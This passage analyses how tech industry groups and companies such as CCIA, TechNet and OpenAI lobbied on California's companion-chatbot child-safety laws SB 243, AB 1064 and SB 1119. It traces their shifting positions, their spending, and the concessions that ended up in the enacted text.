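In July, CCIA warned that SB 243 might cover everyday tools such as tutoring software. By 9 September, five days after the amendments, its tone had changed. In the press release *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), CCIA policy manager Aodhan Downey credited the bill with providing "a safer environment for children" without "an overbroad ban on AI products". The bill still contained the definition that had worried CCIA, though with more exemptions. The release also described SB 243 as banning addictive reward structures, but the amendments had deleted that ban, so the release's author was probably working from an older text. This makes it hard to tell which changes led CCIA to soften its position.

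CalMatters reported in October that CCIA had ended up supporting the bill, in an article LAist republished as *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*. The only evidence it quoted was Downey's September statement, which did not say that CCIA supported the bill. The Senate floor analysis still listed CCIA as opposed on 10 September. In an interview with Lima-Strong published two weeks later, Downey called SB 243 "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. This was weak praise, because CCIA had told legislators that AB 1064 would "strongly disincentivize" companies from offering minors any chatbot at all, according to Wolffe's *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*.

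Chamber of Progress was more favorable to SB 243. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called the bill "practical, targeted, and workable" in a Times of San Diego opinion article that circulated in the legislature before the final votes. He also argued that AB 1064's definition would cover nearly every AI tool. TechNet had made much the same complaint about SB 243's definition in July.

TechNet's Robert Boykin conceded that SB 243 "establishes clearer rules" but told Lima-Strong that the group still had unspecified "concerns with its approach". The legislature had refused two of TechNet's main requests, to exclude general-purpose chatbots and to remove the provision allowing private lawsuits, so its continued opposition is unsurprising.

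### Requests for a veto

The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (15 September 2025) reported that industry organisations were urging Newsom to veto both SB 243 and AB 1064. But in the interview behind the article, Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, confirmed only that CCIA would ask for a veto of AB 1064. She believed that TechNet planned to request a veto of SB 243, but TechNet did not respond to the newspaper, and no available document shows that it sent a letter requesting one.

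Stokes named AB 1064's private right of action among her concerns. SB 243 also had one, so CCIA was apparently willing to accept private lawsuits if the duties they enforced were narrow enough.

The American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto both bills. In letters that Lima-Strong obtained, it argued that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that smaller companies would struggle to afford. Startups have less money for lawyers, but SB 243's injury requirement should discourage the most speculative claims. Company size cannot fully explain the split, because TechNet also represents some of the largest companies.

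### Lobbying and advertising money

Most of the visible campaign targeted AB 1064. Lima-Strong searched Meta's library of political advertisements and found that TechNet had spent about $10,000 on more than a dozen California ads opposing that bill. The American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. Lima-Strong described no ads aimed at SB 243.

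The press reported larger sums, but none covers lobbying on SB 243 alone. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million on lobbying in the first six months of the session. That figure came from Tech Oversight California, a critic of the industry, and seems to cover a group of AI bills.

The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) put Google's 2025 lobbying spending in Sacramento at more than $3 million and Meta's at nearly $5 million. Both companies' spending jumped in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. Bauer-Kahan claimed that social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session, and that AB 1064 never reached the governor's desk as a result. The newspaper found the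 sum hard to verify, and the bill did reach Newsom.

### Statements at signature

Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October and vetoed AB 1064 a few hours later. He wrote that AB 1064 might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, an argument close to the associations' own. TechNet thanked him for the veto, and the American Innovators Network (2025) commended his leadership. Neither statement mentioned SB 243, although both groups had opposed it. The Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots* (Wong and Christopher, 2025) still listed TechNet among the bill's opponents that day.

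Stokes repeated Downey's praise for SB 243 almost word for word in *California's Legislative Push for Tech Regulation* (2025), a review of the session that CCIA updated after the signing. She gave the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, a year later than the actual date.

OpenAI welcomed the law. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press report, its spokesperson Jamie Radice said California was "helping shape a more responsible approach to AI development and deployment". Radice did not say what OpenAI would change to comply.

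The statement also does not show what OpenAI wanted while the bill was pending. In August, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom warning against a patchwork of state AI rules, but that argument is too general to establish a position on SB 243. Wong and Christopher reported that Meta opposed AB 1064 but did not give Meta's view of SB 243.

Some companies had already announced features similar to those SB 243 requires. In September 2025 Meta said it was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and disordered eating with teenagers, and referring teenagers to expert resources instead. OpenAI was introducing controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenager's. Character.AI had added a disclaimer reminding users that its chats were fictional and generated by AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

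The companies made these changes before Newsom signed the bill, at a time of lawsuits, damaging press reports and a federal inquiry into chatbots. The changes may have made compliance cheaper, but they are not evidence that the companies supported SB 243 or acted because of it. They also would not always have been enough to comply with the law. Meta's block, for example, applied to teenagers, whereas SB 243 requires a suicide protocol for users of every age.

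### Compliance since January 2026

Operators have had to publish details of their suicide protocols since SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Users can learn from a published protocol what an operator intends to do, but not how reliably its chatbot does it. No official figures will be available until the annual reports come out.

OpenAI (2026) listed its protections for teenagers in a letter to Newsom, dated 28 August 2026, about a later bill. They included break reminders, notifications to parents in high-risk situations, and stronger default safeguards on self-harm. The letter does not mention SB 243 and mostly concerns users aged 13 to 17, so it does not show whether OpenAI complies with that law, which also protects adults.

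TechNet told legislators in a 2026 letter that the industry was "still building compliance infrastructure" for SB 243. It presumably meant the annual reports, since it acknowledged that the disclosure and suicide-protocol requirements were already in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter in its July 2026 analysis of SB 1119.

### From a ballot measure to SB 1119

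When Newsom vetoed AB 1064, he said he wanted to build on SB 243 with another children's bill the following year. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*, AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media, promised to try again. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had dismissed SB 243 as "basically a Nothing Burger".

Within months, Common Sense Media was working with OpenAI, which had praised the law, on a ballot measure that would have set comprehensive rules for chatbots. OpenAI calls the measure the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that child-safety advocates and civil society groups criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the effort.

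Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then included much of the measure's framework in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires operators to either determine users' ages or treat every user as a child. Operators must also assess risks to children before releasing a chatbot, offer parental controls and undergo independent audits. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

The enacted text of SB 1119, as reproduced by GovBuddy, replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors (the AI disclosure, the three-hour reminder and the limits on sexual content) with a longer set of protections for children. It leaves the rest of SB 243 unchanged, including the suicide protocol, the annual reports and the right to sue.

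The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties do not start until 1 July. On a plain reading, neither law will require break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors in the first half of 2027. This gap is probably unintentional.

### The associations' objections to SB 1119

The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee about SB 1119 on 14 April, on behalf of a coalition that included CCIA, SIIA and the Civil Justice Association of California. The coalition's position was "oppose unless amended", meaning it would drop its opposition if the bill was amended enough. The letter was friendlier than the one against SB 243 the year before. It called SB 1119 "an important step in the right direction" and welcomed the subject's return to the legislature after the ballot proposals. As with SB 243 and AB 1064, the associations were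 more accommodating toward a bill when they disliked the alternative.

The coalition also asked legislators to learn from SB 243 before going further, and said the law would not take effect until 1 July 2027. Only the reporting requirement starts on that date. The suicide protocols and notices had already been in force for more than three months, so the error made the case for waiting look stronger than it was.

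TechNet, which had the dates right, wrote separately that SB 243 and SB 1119 overlapped. Operators would have to follow two rules on reminders for minors, two suicide protocols and two definitions of prohibited sexual content. An injured child could sue under either law, and public prosecutors could bring a case over the same conduct. TechNet called these "direct operational conflicts", which overstates the problem. An operator that reminded a child every hour, for example, would satisfy SB 243's three-hour rule and probably SB 1119's requirement of periodic notices too. But the laws did duplicate each other, and the committee's staff suggested aligning them.

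The final text removed two of the overlaps by deleting SB 243's rules on reminders and sexual content for known minors. Operators that admit children will still have to follow two sets of rules on suicide, and an injured child may have a claim under both laws.

TechNet also objected to the return of independent audits. It said the legislature had removed them from SB 243 "following industry engagement" about their cost and the risk of exposing confidential information. This is the clearest public statement that lobbying helped remove the audits in 2025, though TechNet, as a lobbying group, has an interest in claiming credit.

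The American Innovators Network argued that annual risk assessments and audits would be disproportionately expensive for startups. The table compares the main objections from all three letters with the enacted law.

| Objection | Raised by | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are costly, and the attorney general should not write the rules for them or share reports with researchers | California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Audits every two years instead of annually, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots; no rules from the attorney general and no access for researchers |
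| Audits and annual risk assessments burden startups | American Innovators Network | No audits before 2032 for operators with revenue under $500 million; risk assessments for all operators that admit children, but only before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Psychological harm to a "reasonable child" is too subjective | California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Kept, but a child suing over emotional harm must show serious distress |
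| Punitive damages are excessive | California Chamber of Commerce coalition, TechNet | No mention of punitive damages; civil penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |
| "Excessively sycophantic" is too vague | California Chamber of Commerce coalition, American Innovators Network | Replaced by "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" |
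| The privacy rule would bar nearly all use of children's data | California Chamber of Commerce coalition | Covers only data gathered through the chatbot, and allows uses needed for the service, safety or legal compliance |
| Limits of one hour per session and two hours a day are too rigid | TechNet | Kept as default settings that a parent can change |
| The definition covers general-purpose chatbots | TechNet | Kept |

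The associations got many of the detailed changes they wanted, but they failed to keep audits out of the law and, for the second year running, to get general-purpose chatbots excluded. As in 2025, the order of the letters and amendments does not show who persuaded whom. For example, the committee's own staff had suggested clarifying the language on sycophancy.

The American Innovators Network gained the most obvious concession. A startup with $20 million in revenue that offers a companion chatbot to teenagers will not need an audit until 2032, unless it grows past the threshold. From July 2027 it will still need a crisis protocol, parental controls, and a risk assessment before it releases a new chatbot. It could avoid most of these duties by excluding children, but it would then have to determine its users' ages and publicly explain how it did so.

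### OpenAI's endorsement of SB 1119

OpenAI took a public position on SB 1119 before the final vote, which no chatbot company is known to have done on SB 243. Its letter to Newsom is dated 28 August 2026, and the legislature passed the bill on 31 August. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) announced the company's support publicly that day. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, endorsed the main requirements, including age checks, audits and limits on targeted advertising. She also left room for later changes, writing that further study could "help improve key provisions".

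OpenAI formally endorsed SB 1119 on 9 September, the day before Newsom signed it, as one of four California bills named in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). The committee's July analysis had not listed the company among the bill's supporters or opponents, and the Senate had already passed an earlier version 39–0. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, admitted that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four bills and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say whether SB 1119 was one of the bills it had reconsidered.

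OpenAI also had commercial reasons to like the bill. SB 1119 grew out of a measure that OpenAI had backed, and its requirements resemble the features of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had just launched for users under 18. O'Leary praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. The final text requires operators to turn memory off by default for younger children, but lets them leave it on for those aged 16 and 17 with effective safeguards. A company that already has a teenage version of its product, with parental controls and age prediction, will spend less to comply than a competitor that must build all of this by July 2027.

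By the end of August, TechNet's letter was not a reliable guide to OpenAI's position on audits. OpenAI, a TechNet member as of the previous October, endorsed mandatory audits about two months after the committee published TechNet's objection to them. OpenAI was commenting on a later version of the bill, which required less frequent audits, so TechNet might have softened its position too.
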